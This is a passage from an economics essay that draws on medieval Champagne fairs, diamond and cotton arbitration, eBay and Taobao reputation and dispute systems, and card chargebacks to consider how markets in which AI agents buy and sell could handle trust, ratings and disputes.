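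The early history of the Champagne fairs supports Ogilvie's account. The counts promised safe passage to all merchants, and when a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, the count demanded compensation for them. The counts earned so much from the fairs that they did not need to sell privileges to local traders. Italian and Provençal merchants began to appoint consuls, officers who spoke for them and sometimes judged their internal disputes, only in the 1240s, about sixty years after they started coming. Flemish merchants never had their own court there. In 1294, when a messenger from the fairs asked the guild consuls of Siena to prosecute a defaulter, they sent him to the town's chief magistrate, who they said had more power. In *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, Ogilvie concludes that the fairs thrived while rulers served all merchants and declined once they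 served only privileged groups.

The decline also shows what merchants could do to a ruler by leaving. In 1262 the Flemish had stayed away because a customs collector on their route mistreated them. After Champagne passed to the French crown, the king repeatedly made Italian merchants pay to go on trading, and in January 1297 his officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The wardens then banned the merchants whom this left unable to pay their debts. The Flemish stopped coming that year, and the yearly tax revenue of the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. War between France and Flanders contributed to the fall, so the boycott doesn't account for all of it. The merchants' departure still cost the crown a great deal, as the embargo model predicts, but the prospect of that loss had not stopped a king who wanted money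 for a war.

Both views of guilds may be partly right. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that a guild's monopoly at home gave each member something to lose, which made members obey when the guild called an embargo. If so, the exclusion that Ogilvie objects to helped the guild protect its members. It is hard to tell whether outsiders lost more than the members' safety was worth, because charters that list privileges do not record the trade that outsiders would have done. An association of sellers strong enough to discipline an online platform might also be able to keep new sellers off it, and the harm to them would be similarly hard to weigh against the protection of members.

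### Diamond dealers and cotton merchants

In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied the diamond trade, particularly the Diamond Dealers Club in New York. Dealers routinely sell diamonds on credit, even though the stones are small, easy to hide and very valuable. A dealer who took the stones without paying could leave the country before a court acted.

The club had about 2,000 members and vetted applicants. Each member agreed to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel anyone who went to court instead. Many diamond businesses pass from parents to children, so even a dealer close to retirement has reason to protect the family's standing in the trade.

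The arbitrators are diamond dealers, and they rely on trade custom more than on law. They write no opinions, and they keep a case secret as long as the loser pays. If he doesn't, the club posts his picture in its trading hall and notifies diamond exchanges in other countries, so an unpaid award can end a dealer's career worldwide. Secrecy protects the reputation of a member who loses an honest disagreement. But without written reasons, a member who suspects that the arbitrators made a mistake or favoured a friend has little evidence.

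Bernstein's *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) describes a private legal system that American cotton merchants and mills have maintained since the mid-1800s. Its tribunals are quick and cheap, and they explain their decisions in written opinions. Most traders know and understand the rules, and losers usually pay promptly. A loser who refuses to pay risks expulsion from the trade association, whose other members learn of it.

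Most disagreements never reach arbitration. When Bernstein surveyed mills in 1997, they told her that they tried to work things out first and went to arbitration only if talks failed. Traders often punished a breach mildly, by refusing to deal for a while or spreading a little gossip, and then went back to normal. These penalties are much gentler than the permanent record in the model by Milgrom and colleagues, and they suit a trade in which people sometimes make honest mistakes.

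Bernstein argues that ordinary commercial law makes such leniency riskier. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets courts interpret a contract in light of how the parties have behaved. If a mill accepts one late shipment without complaint, a judge might treat late shipments as acceptable. The private system reduces that risk, so traders can be more lenient.

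In both trades, the winner can ask a state court to enforce an unpaid award. Cotton traders pay promptly, so winners should seldom need to. But prompt payment, like a medieval court with few cases, is hard to interpret, because traders may pay out of fear of exclusion or because they know a judge would make them pay anyway.

The diamond system has weakened since Bernstein described it. Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*, gives three reasons. Low-wage workers in India have displaced better-paid western merchants. Consumers have demanded political oversight of diamond networks that used to be secretive. De Beers, the dominant mining company, has found that it can bypass dealers and sell to consumers under its own brand. These changes reduced the value of a dealer's future trade, and so reduced what he stood to lose by cheating, without any failure by the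 arbitrators. A private tribunal can therefore lose its authority when the market around it changes, even if it decides cases fairly.

### What agent markets have in common with these groups

The groups that punished cheats most effectively were small enough for news to reach everybody who mattered. The two leading Maghribi merchants of the eleventh century had around 550 associates between them, and about 15% of the content of the Maghribis' letters concerned other traders' behaviour. Software agents could exchange this information with almost no effort, but the open registries for agents are far larger than these groups, and most of their reviewers appear to be fake. A marketplace that admitted only firms it had identified would be more like a diamond club, and it could check every member's record before every deal.

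Members of these groups also had a lot to lose by leaving. A diamond dealer who lost his membership lost his livelihood and perhaps his standing among relatives and neighbours. A business that sells mostly through one platform would be in a similar position if the platform expelled it, but a household that uses a shopping agent twice a year could ignore an award against it with little consequence. Platforms can deal with this by making such buyers pay in advance, so that the party most able to cheat is the seller, who also has more to lose.

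Many members of the older trading groups both bought and sold. Among Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the records, 71% acted both as merchants and as other merchants' agents, compared with 21% in twelfth-century Genoa. A rule that favored agents too much would have hurt such a trader when he hired one. Diamond dealers also buy from and sell to each other. In most AI agent commerce, one side is a consumer who only buys and the other is a shop that only sells, so neither has a personal stake in rules that are fair to both. Marketplaces where AI agents hire each other may have less of this problem.

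Agent markets have few shared customs so far. A cotton mill can order a standard grade, and a third party can test whether the bales match it, but data sellers have no comparable grade for a "clean" customer list. They could agree on one, such as a limit of 1% duplicates, and large buyers may insist on it after receiving enough poor lists.

Members of all these groups could turn to a public court, even if they seldom did. So can marketplace members who have signed contracts under their real names in countries where courts will enforce an award. In an open blockchain registry, however, the loser may be an empty, anonymous account, leaving the winner with nobody to sue.

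## Field studies of online reputation scores

Online marketplaces resemble agent markets more closely than guilds or diamond clubs do. Their members are strangers who trade small sums and can often open a new account. Economists have studied eBay more than any other marketplace. It publicly shows every seller's record and has changed its rules several times, so researchers can compare behavior before and after a change.

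### How eBay's feedback works

After a sale, the buyer can rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment, and the seller can rate the buyer. A member's score is the number of different people who left a positive rating minus the number who left a negative one. Buyers normally pay before the seller ships, so they bear most of the risk, and sellers' scores matter much more than buyers'.

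eBay arrived at these rules gradually. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, recount that in 1996 any member could rate any other, whether or not they had traded. By 2000 eBay accepted ratings only from the two parties to a sale. The open blockchain registries for AI agents, where anyone can rate an agent, have gone back to the 1996 rule. In 2007 eBay added anonymous ratings that only buyers could give, on a scale of one to five, for things like the accuracy of the description and the speed of shipping. In May 2008 it took away sellers' power to leave neutral or negative ratings for buyers.

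In 2007, eBay did not judge whether ratings were fair. A rating stayed up unless a court ordered its removal, the buyer had not paid, or both sides agreed to withdraw it. If the $600 customer list had been sold on eBay, the buyer could have left a negative rating and the seller could have replied that a few repeated entries are normal. Later customers would have had to decide for themselves whom to believe.

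### What a good record is worth

Most early studies compared sellers with different scores and found that better scores went with higher prices. But sellers with long records also tend to write better listings and may have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran an experiment that removed these differences. One of them, John Swanson, an established postcard dealer with a score above 2,000, opened seven new accounts and sorted vintage postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots. He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established account and the other to a new one, and gave buyers of both the same service.

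Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under his own name and 56% of those he listed under new names. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers would pay about 8.1% more to the established name, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from customers who remembered Swanson. Counting each bidder once per lot, earlier buyers who had rated him made up 24% of the bidders on his own lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots. The experiment therefore measures the value of an established name, and the public score is only part of that value.

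The researchers then bought lots from three of the new accounts to leave them one or two negative ratings, and Swanson listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots, compared with 16 for the clean accounts, and their prices were no lower. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Buyers did have reason to notice an early complaint, though. In eBay sales from one day in 1999, new sellers with one earlier bad rating drew a neutral or negative rating on 2.5% of sales, compared with 0.7% for those with clean records. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score on the listing and never opened the comments. A buyer's AI agent could easily read all of them.

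In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu followed eBay sellers over time. In the version published in 2010, a typical seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating, and later negatives arrived 25% faster. They think sellers try less hard after the first negative because they have less reputation left to protect. To check whether buyers had become harsher, they had a student compare sellers' first and second negative comments without knowing which came first. The student judged the second comment nastier in 51% of cases, which is no different from chance. Sellers also received more negatives than usual just before they left eBay.

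These results fit the theory that a trader with little future trade has little reason to be honest. They don't prove it, because illness, for example, could make a seller ship late, lose sales and then quit. In the postcard experiment, the researchers placed the negative ratings themselves, so nothing else about the seller had changed, and buyers did not react.

### Why almost every score is high

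Bolton and colleagues examined roughly 743,000 eBay members and found that 67% had a perfect percentage of positive ratings and 80.5% were above 99%. Yet a study they cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied after about 21% of sales. Many unhappy buyers evidently left no rating or left a positive one anyway.

One reason was that buyers feared retaliation from sellers. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) examined all of eBay's electronics sales from July 2007 to July 2009. Before the rule change, sellers responded with a neutral or negative rating to 37% of the neutral or negative ratings they received, and to 0.04% of the positive ones. In the data of Bolton and colleagues, sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day. Retaliation also gave sellers leverage, since a buyer who had just received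 a negative rating was more likely to agree to withdraw both ratings.

The anonymous ratings of 2007 showed that some buyers hid their dissatisfaction in public. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against almost none of these buyers, but they retaliated against 47% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating and also complained publicly.

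Before eBay chose the new ratings, Bolton and colleagues tested the options in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three bidders competed for a good, and the seller then decided what quality to deliver. Adding a rating that only buyers could give raised the total gains from trade by 27% over the old rules. Hiding both ratings until each side had submitted one raised them by 16%, but that increase could be due to chance. Every student both bought and sold, so a seller's retaliation could hurt any buyer, whereas about a third of eBay members had not done both.

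Although the 2008 change freed buyers to complain, the share of negative ratings fell by half, low detailed ratings fell by 19%, and disputes fell by 17%. Hui and colleagues attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to better service from those who stayed. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied the same change and credited all of the improvement to better service. Hui and colleagues reply that the 2016 study sampled sellers who had already lasted more than a year and so were less likely to quit. When they applied their own method to that sample, they still traced 48% to 58% of the gain to poor sellers losing business. Neither team had a comparison group of sellers who kept the old rules, so other changes in 2008 may have contributed.

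Barring sellers from rating buyers negatively also had a drawback. Sellers told Bolton and colleagues about buyers who made unfounded complaints or threatened bad ratings to get concessions. The researchers judged this a small problem at the time. It could grow if buyers' agents learned that complaining brings refunds, because sellers could no longer warn each other through ratings.

Buyers also leave no rating when they are indifferent or want to avoid trouble. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) measured the share of all an eBay seller's sales that drew a positive rating, so a missing rating counted against the seller. This measure varied much more between sellers than the public percentage did. After a bad purchase, many buyers bought less on eBay altogether, so much of the punishment fell on the platform and its honest sellers. When eBay ranked sellers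 who did well on the hidden measure higher in search results for randomly chosen buyers, those buyers were more likely to return. A platform therefore has its own reason to police bad sellers, and it has data that the public score leaves out.

Average ratings also rose over time in five online marketplaces, as Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) show in *Reputation Inflation*. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and Horton attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards, and the rest may reflect happier customers. The researchers argue that raters find it unpleasant or risky to harm someone with a bad rating, so they give five stars where they would once have given four. Once most sellers have five, a four looks like a complaint, so raters avoid it as well. Raters were candid when the marketplace introduced private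 feedback, but their ratings began to climb once it made that feedback public.

Some sellers buy their ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for young products, which suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products. The reviewers usually bought the product, and the seller then repaid them outside Amazon. Ratings for AI agents that count only paid deals could be manipulated in the same way. Cabral and Hortacsu point out that an eBay seller could also build a score by making many small purchases, because the score added up ratings earned as a buyer and as a seller.

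### What a guarantee adds

A rating warns later customers but does not return the victim's money. eBay eventually began to refund buyers whose goods never arrived or did not match the description. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) estimates what this protection added on a site that already gave a badge to sellers with good records. It is the most direct comparison available between reputation alone and reputation backed by platform refunds.

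Buyers paid a smaller premium for the badge, since they had less to fear from a seller without one. Sellers' quality improved, and poor sellers left at a higher rate. Total welfare, meaning the combined gains of everyone in the market, rose by an estimated 2.9%. If the platform recovers the refund from the seller, a bad sale costs that seller money at once, even if no later customer reads the complaint.

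The gain is modest partly because reputation scores were already limiting low-quality sellers. Saeedi (2019), in *Reputation and adverse selection*, estimated that without a reputation system, low-quality sellers would take a larger share of eBay's market and prices would fall. The 2.9% welfare gain depends on assumptions about what buyers value, because nobody can observe welfare directly. It is also the gain from adding a guarantee to a reputation system that already worked. A new agent marketplace with no records might gain more from a guarantee, or might attract more fraud.

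Evidence from China suggests that the second outcome is possible. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay. They argue that buyers who expect a refund trust sellers more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers and encourages them to cheat. Stronger buyer protection on Eachnet was associated with less favourable evaluations of sellers. The two findings may differ because one site was better at identifying cheats and making them pay. If a platform funded a guarantee but could not reliably charge the seller at fault, buyers would be less careful and cheating would cost sellers no more than before. Buyers' agents could make this worse if their operators told them to skip checks on guaranteed purchases.

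### Many small sales and one large fraud

An eBay score counts the people who left ratings, regardless of how much they spent, so a positive rating for a $5 postcard adds as much as one for a $5,000 watch. Suppose a dealer like Swanson sells 100 lots a month and earns $1.23 more on each because of his name. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that extra $123 a month is worth $1,107 today, even if a new account never caught up. If he can start again under another name, a single fraud that brings in much more than that is profitable, even when every buyer hears about it. He would also lose some sales, which raises the figure somewhat, but it would still be far below the value of a $20,000 order for server hardware.

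Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. A record of small sales will expose a careless seller, because he will be careless with cheap items too. But someone who ships 25 cheap items perfectly in order to steal on the twenty-sixth sale has the same record as an honest seller until the theft. Software makes this strategy easier, since an agent can complete 25 small deals in an afternoon.

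A marketplace could show the largest deal a seller has completed alongside the number of ratings. A buyer could then see that 2,000 postcard sales at under $50 each are little evidence of how the seller would handle a $20,000 order. The marketplace could also hold the payment in escrow when a deal is many times larger than any on the seller's record, and rely on ratings for the many small deals, where escrow would cost more than it saves.

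### What an agent's score should attach to

On eBay, a score belongs to an account, which is usually run by one person or firm. An AI agent acts for a principal, but it also relies on a model made by one company and an operator that writes its instructions and connects its tools. Any of them could cause a bad sale, and a single star rating doesn't show which one did.

A score for the model would build up quickly, because thousands of agents might use the same one. It would help buyers predict errors such as misread orders. But an honest firm and a fraudster can rent the same model, so the fraudster would start with a good score and lose almost nothing by damaging it. A score for the operator would reflect poor instructions and missing checks, and an operator with many customers has a reputation worth protecting. A score for the agent alone would be easy to abandon.

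Deterrence depends on penalizing the principal, who keeps the proceeds of misconduct. A score that stays with the principal through every change of agent or model does this, provided that somebody has verified the principal's identity. It is less useful for predicting mistakes, because the agent acting under that name can change.

Marketplaces could keep the main score with the principal and record which operator and model handled each deal. In eBay's detailed ratings, buyers judged the description and the shipping separately. To separate an agent's mistakes from its principal's, buyers could likewise rate whether the agent described the goods accurately and whether the principal delivered what the agent had promised. In the $600 dispute, these ratings would at least show whether other customers had also misunderstood the seller's agent when it called a list clean.

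An update to a seller's model makes its old ratings less reliable. Suppose a seller has 2,000 positive ratings and 20 negatives, or 99.0% positive, and its new model triples the rate of bad sales from 1% to 3%. After 100 more rated sales, the lifetime figure would typically fall only to 98.9%, while a score covering just the latest 100 sales would fall to 97%, which buyers could notice. But short records are noisy, and a seller whose rate of bad sales had stayed at 1% would still get three or more negatives in about 8% of such batches.

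Resetting the score to zero after each update would be worse. In the postcard experiment, buyers paid sellers with new names less and bought from them less often, although the goods and service were the same. Honest sellers would take that loss at every update, and some would put off updates that fix faults. When eBay introduced its detailed ratings in 2007, it kept the old scores and started the new averages, which covered only the past 12 months, alongside them.

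When a supplier changes a model, the records of every agent that uses it go out of date on the same day. Ten sales by one agent would show little about the new version, but ten sales by each of 300 agents would give 3,000 results, more than enough to detect a rise in bad results from 1% to 3%. Only the platform or the supplier is likely to have all those results, so an individual seller would need one of them to share the finding. The seller's customers would need it too, because the scores they saw would still come mostly from the old model.

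## How eBay, PayPal and the card networks decide disputes

When a seller's score fails to prevent a bad sale, eBay, PayPal and the card networks can still return the buyer's money. They do this every day for strangers who will never deal with each other again.

Suppose a buyer pays $600 for a used camera listed as fully working, but the flash is dead. The buyer can complain to eBay if the sale took place there, to PayPal if it handled the payment, or to the bank that issued the card used to pay.

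### A complaint to eBay

eBay accepts two main complaints from buyers: that an item never arrived, or that it did not match its description. The dead flash belongs to the second kind, and the buyer has to approach the seller first. According to eBay's *Manage returns, missing items, and refunds for sellers*, the seller then has three business days to accept a return or offer another reasonable solution. For a faulty item, the seller must refund the price or replace the camera, and must also pay the return postage. If the seller stays silent, eBay may refund the buyer and bill the seller without asking for the camera back.

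If the buyer and seller have not agreed after three business days, either can ask eBay to decide. eBay normally answers within 48 hours. When the buyer wins, eBay pays the refund itself, recovers the money from the seller, and records that the seller failed to resolve the case. The loser has 30 days to appeal, again to eBay, with new evidence such as photographs of the flash working, and usually gets a final answer within 48 hours.

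If the camera never arrives, the outcome depends almost entirely on the tracking record. The buyer has 30 days from the estimated delivery date to report the loss. According to eBay's pages for sellers in Singapore, the seller needs a delivery record showing the date and address, plus a signature if the total is $750 or more. The signature threshold differs slightly between countries, but where it is $750, the seller of a $600 camera could win without a signature, even if a thief took the parcel from the doorstep.

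Real cases seem to follow this pattern. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) studied 72,023 disputes from 2010 to 2019 that eBay's staff decided for one side or the other. In the missing-parcel cases, words such as "porch", "mailman" and "stolen" appeared more often when the seller won. Some missing-parcel reports never reach staff. If tracking shows a delivery after the buyer complains, eBay closes the request within 24 hours unless the buyer asks it to step in.

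### A complaint to PayPal

PayPal also covers goods that did not arrive or were "significantly not as described". Under the terms PayPal (2026) updated in January, the buyer of the camera has 30 days from delivery to open a dispute, or 180 days from payment if that comes sooner. For a missing item, the limit is 180 days from payment. Once the buyer opens a dispute, PayPal freezes the $600 in the seller's account until the dispute ends.

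The two sides have 20 days to reach an agreement. Either can turn the dispute into a claim for PayPal to decide. If neither does so in time, PayPal closes the case and the buyer gets nothing. According to PayPal's *How do I handle a dispute or problem with a Buyer?*, a seller who has not responded within the first 10 days loses automatically if the buyer makes a claim. PayPal usually decides claims within 10 days. It accepts as evidence tracking numbers, signatures, proof of a refund and, for digital goods, proof that the buyer downloaded the file. It may ask the buyer for receipts or an outside evaluation and may require the buyer to send the camera back. The buyer pays that postage even after winning, unlike on eBay.

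Sellers pay the fees, and PayPal charges a higher fee to those who had more than 100 sales in the previous three months and faced claims on at least 1.5% of them. Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting payment disputes, puts the standard fee at $15 and the higher one at $30. PayPal waives the standard fee if the two sides settle or the buyer never makes a claim, so a seller who expects to lose is better off refunding early.

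PayPal decides disputes "in its sole discretion", and its decision is final unless the loser has new evidence or can point to an error in the process. PayPal hears that appeal itself. A buyer who paid by card through PayPal and loses there can still go to the card issuer, but a buyer who goes to the card issuer first cannot then go to PayPal.

### A complaint to the bank

In a chargeback, the buyer's bank reverses the card payment, and the shop's bank then takes the money back from the shop and passes on the complaint. The buyer's deadline for complaining depends on the kind of dispute. Visa allows up to 540 days for some delayed deliveries, such as pre-orders and travel.

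The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as its listing and photographs of the camera taken before it was shipped. Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes* gives the limit as 30 days, after which the shop loses and a $7 fee is due. There is no fee if the shop accepts the loss within 10 days. The shop may have less time to respond, because the payment company between it and the bank can set an earlier deadline.

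If the evidence does not satisfy the buyer's bank, that bank can begin what Visa calls pre-arbitration, in which the two banks try again to agree. According to Chargeflow, the buyer's bank has 30 days to begin, the shop's bank has 30 days to respond, and the buyer's bank then has 10 days to ask Visa for a ruling. Including the shop's 30 days, up to 100 days can pass before Visa receives the case. Visa then charges $600 for the ruling, as much as the camera cost. Few banks would take a dispute of this size that far, so in practice one of the two gives way. The buyer and the shop are not parties to the last stage. Only the banks can appeal Visa's ruling, according to ServiceNow's *About pre-arbitration and arbitration* (2026).

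Bank staff now use AI tools on these cases. In April 2026 Visa announced software that predicts how a dispute will turn out and summarises the shop's documents for the analyst who decides. Another tool fills in the shop's side of the questionnaire. In some disputes, then, one program will write the evidence and another will summarise it before any person reads it.

### Why these systems can handle so many cases

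Colin Rule directed online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011. His *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017) describes a system that handles disputes in steps. Software first helps the buyer work out what went wrong, the two sides then negotiate, and the company decides only the disputes that remain. The buyer picks a reason from a form, and the software writes the opening message, because disputes that began with an insult seldom recovered. His team also looked for disputes it could prevent. Many were about who should pay for returning an item, so eBay had sellers state this in the listing, and disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

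eBay saves the most work by accepting only a narrow range of claims. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) gives the example of a phone whose battery sets fire to the buyer's house and burns his family. eBay would refund the price of the phone, and the buyer would have to go to court for the rest. Because the refund cannot exceed the price, eBay does not have to estimate the buyer's losses. When eBay began to cover more expensive goods, it had to write much longer rules. In 2014, its vehicle protection covered hidden damage only to the engine, body, transmission or frame of vehicles less than 10 years old, and in most cases only if the repair cost more than $1,000.

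eBay's general guarantee left services out altogether. Del Duca and colleagues explain that a buyer cannot send a service back, and that its quality is often a matter of opinion. Much of what AI agents buy from each other is likely to be a service or a piece of data, which puts it in the category that eBay found hardest to judge.

eBay, PayPal and the banks can enforce decisions because they control the money. The private judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues could only publish the names of traders who refused to pay. PayPal already holds the seller's $600 when it rules, eBay can bill the seller, and a bank can reverse the payment, so none of them needs the loser's cooperation. They can also spread the cost of judging. eBay considered charging a fee to file a complaint, but Rule's team saw that hardly anyone would pay $30 to recover $50. eBay paid for the system instead, reasoning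 that buyers who trust it buy more.

### Sixty million disputes a year

Writers on the subject often repeat that eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, nearly all of them without staff. The number seems to come from Rule, who wrote in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2013) that the systems his team had built "now handle more than 60 million disputes per year". He cited no document for it. Del Duca and colleagues, including Rule, repeated the figure in 2014. Rule's 2017 article cites a BBC story from February 2015, published after he first used the figure. Tsurel and colleagues cite Rule, and later studies cite the 2014 article. The figure therefore comes from one well-placed insider and describes eBay in about 2011 or 2012. By the time he published it, he headed a company that sold dispute systems.

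The figure of 60 million disputes a year also fits poorly with Rule's other numbers. In 2017 he wrote that about 1% of purchases on eBay led to a problem and that eBay sold more than $80 billion of goods a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes would mean six billion purchases averaging about $13 each, but he put the average dispute at $100. The 60 million may include complaints about PayPal payments on other websites, or the 1% may leave out some kinds of dispute.

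The claim about staff appears in PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*, an undated article that puts the share handled without a human at 90%. Much of this automation dealt with a simple kind of case, in which the winning bidder in an eBay auction never paid and the seller wanted back the fee that eBay had charged for the sale, usually 1% or 2% of the price. Software asked the bidder for an explanation, and the seller could then give the bidder a strike. Bidders who collected too many strikes too quickly lost their accounts. Del Duca and colleagues write that this process closed "tens of millions" of disputes a year with no human involvement, which could be most of the 60 million.

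Software also decided most appeals, granting every bidder's first appeal against a strike without telling bidders that it would. Since 98% of appeals were first appeals, staff had to read very few. This was a sensible way to correct mistakes when only a mark on an account was at stake. It would not work for a $600 refund, because each appeal granted to one side would take money from the other.

Complaints about goods needed more human work. Tsurel and colleagues, three of whom worked at eBay, wrote in 2020 that people resolved most disputes and that each arbitrator could close only a handful an hour. eBay had earlier confirmed to ChannelX (*Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, 2015) that algorithms settled some cases between buyers and sellers, but only those that met specific criteria. The two accounts could both be true if software closed the unpaid bids and the simplest complaints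 about deliveries, while staff read the rest.

### Returning customers and correct decisions

Rule's 2013 article also contains the best-known evidence that the system worked. His team compared several hundred thousand buyers' spending in the three months before and after a given month. Buyers who had filed no dispute spent 108% of their earlier total, those who had filed one spent 114%, and those who had reached an agreement with the seller spent 117%. Even buyers who lost had higher relative spending than buyers who never complained. Relative spending fell below that of the other buyers only when a case lasted more than six weeks, which happened to fewer than 1% of the accounts.

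Rule concluded that going through the dispute process taught buyers to trust the site. But disputes were not randomly assigned, so buyers who filed them may have been keener shoppers or may have just started to buy more. Tsurel and colleagues studied 532,552 buyers and found that purchases fell after a dispute. Buyers who won made 86% as many purchases in the seven weeks after the dispute as in the seven weeks before, and those who lost made 82% as many. Some decline was likely anyway because the earlier weeks included a burst of buying, and the researchers had no comparison group of buyers without disputes.

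Winners and losers behaved much alike in both sets of data. If buyers who lost came back nearly as often as those who won, their return is weak evidence that eBay decided correctly. eBay might keep almost as many customers with quick wrong decisions as with quick right ones.

Little direct evidence exists on whether these disputes are decided correctly. Sellers won 59.6% of the cases that Tsurel and colleagues collected. That figure leaves out every case in which the two sides settled, the buyer withdrew or one side failed to answer, so it doesn't measure how often sellers win overall or how often they should win. eBay gave each case to one arbitrator. A team leader told the researchers that arbitrators would mostly agree, but the researchers report no test of this. About a fifth of the cases were appealed or reopened at least once, and the second arbitrator reversed the first in many of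 them, sometimes because new evidence had arrived.

The researchers also trained a program to predict the arbitrators' rulings. It was right in 96% of cases without an appeal, 88% of cases with one and 80% of cases with two. Because the program learned from the rulings, repeating a mistake that arbitrators made consistently would count as a correct answer. Rulings were harder to predict in cases with appeals, where a second opinion matters most.

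eBay's own data can sometimes show what neither side's evidence would. One buyer paid $142.99 for a phone, complained that the box had arrived empty, and sent photographs. The arbitrator found that the same buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes, all for similar items, and refused the refund. A court would have had trouble obtaining that history for a $143 claim. But the buyer could not easily challenge a conclusion based on records only eBay could search.

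### Taobao's user juries

Taobao, the Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, had too many disputes for its staff. *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, from Alibaba's news site Alizila, reports that about 400 employees handled complaints in a year with 12.7 billion transactions. In 2012 Taobao began letting juries of volunteers decide some cases, and in 2013 it extended this to buyers' complaints against sellers. By the end of 2018, the juries had decided 16 million cases of all kinds.

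If a seller refused a buyer's request, the buyer could choose between Taobao's staff and the jury. Jurors needed an account more than a year old and a good credit history, and had to pass a test. They saw the evidence but not the names, voted separately, and earned points instead of money, whether or not they voted with the majority. The first side to reach a fixed number of votes won. That number was 16 for most of the period with data and 7 for about five months. Taobao then froze the payment or took the refund from the seller's deposit. Sixth Tone reports that Taobao could also lower the loser's rating or bar the loser from the site.

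Taobao sellers complained that most jurors were buyers and would side with other buyers. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, tested this with all 618,329 transaction disputes that juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018. Some 155,520 jurors, about 80% of them buyers, cast 6.2 million votes. Taobao assigned cases more or less at random, and the researchers compared buyers' and sellers' votes on the same case, so any difference between the two groups could not come from one group having seen stronger claims.

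Jurors who were sellers were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. About 40% of all votes went to sellers, so this is a relative increase of roughly a tenth. The gap was about 30% larger when the first few votes were close. It also grew after jurors learned that the majority had often ruled against their own side.

The gap was as large as 23 points among jurors with no experience, and it shrank by 95% by the time they reached the median level of experience. The most active 10% of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes, and at least half of the votes came from jurors who had already voted on more than 10,000 cases.

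Kwan and colleagues then simulated the same cases with the jurors' roles changed, and estimated that the bias altered no more than 2% of outcomes, which is still up to about 12,000 cases in their data. Requiring 16 votes instead of 7 could have doubled the time to a decision and would have reduced affected cases by only 4% to 17%, because the extra jurors tended to be beginners. Sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to beginners would have cut the effect by 40% or more.

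The juries were fast. When seven votes were needed, the median case took 73 minutes, compared with three or four business days for Taobao's staff. Kwan and colleagues say their data contain no "correct outcome", so they could measure only how far two groups of jurors disagreed, not how accurate they were. If buyers and sellers shared a mistaken belief about what counts as a fault, the study would not detect it. Taobao's records show that fewer than 100 of the cases were appealed, a far lower rate than eBay's. Users may have accepted the verdicts or thought an appeal pointless. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) also finds the Taobao system efficient but names transparency among its problems.

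A jury of experienced users could be useful for disputes between agents, because people who trade in a marketplace know what terms usually mean there. But few Taobao shoppers have ever bought a customer list, so jurors deciding whether one with 8% duplicates is "clean" would have to come from the data trade, as the arbitrators at the Diamond Dealers Club come from the diamond trade.

### Criticism of companies as judges

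The legal scholar Rory Van Loo objected in *The Corporation as Courthouse* (2016) that companies' internal departments decide vastly more consumer disputes than courts or arbitrators do, largely out of public view. His later article, *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2021), proposed that the law require fair procedures of online platforms that act as judges.

PayPal writes the rules, holds the money, decides the claim and hears the appeal, and its protection terms do not promise written reasons. Rule had expected eBay to be a credible mediator because it was neither buyer nor seller, but he writes that users rarely saw it as impartial. eBay set sellers' fees and could suspend their accounts, and its choice of which listings to promote could make or ruin a business.

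Sellers have complained for years that eBay and PayPal favour buyers. A December 2015 headline on EcommerceBytes' *Dispute resolution* page, for example, reports that sellers thought eBay sided with buyers over damaged parcels. Sellers on Amazon told a US congressional inquiry, which reported in 2020, that the company suspended accounts with little explanation. These complaints are weak evidence of how often the companies err, since losers tend to think the judge was wrong and winners have no reason to complain. In the data from Tsurel and colleagues, sellers won more of the contested eBay cases than buyers did. But sellers are right that they cannot find out why they lost.

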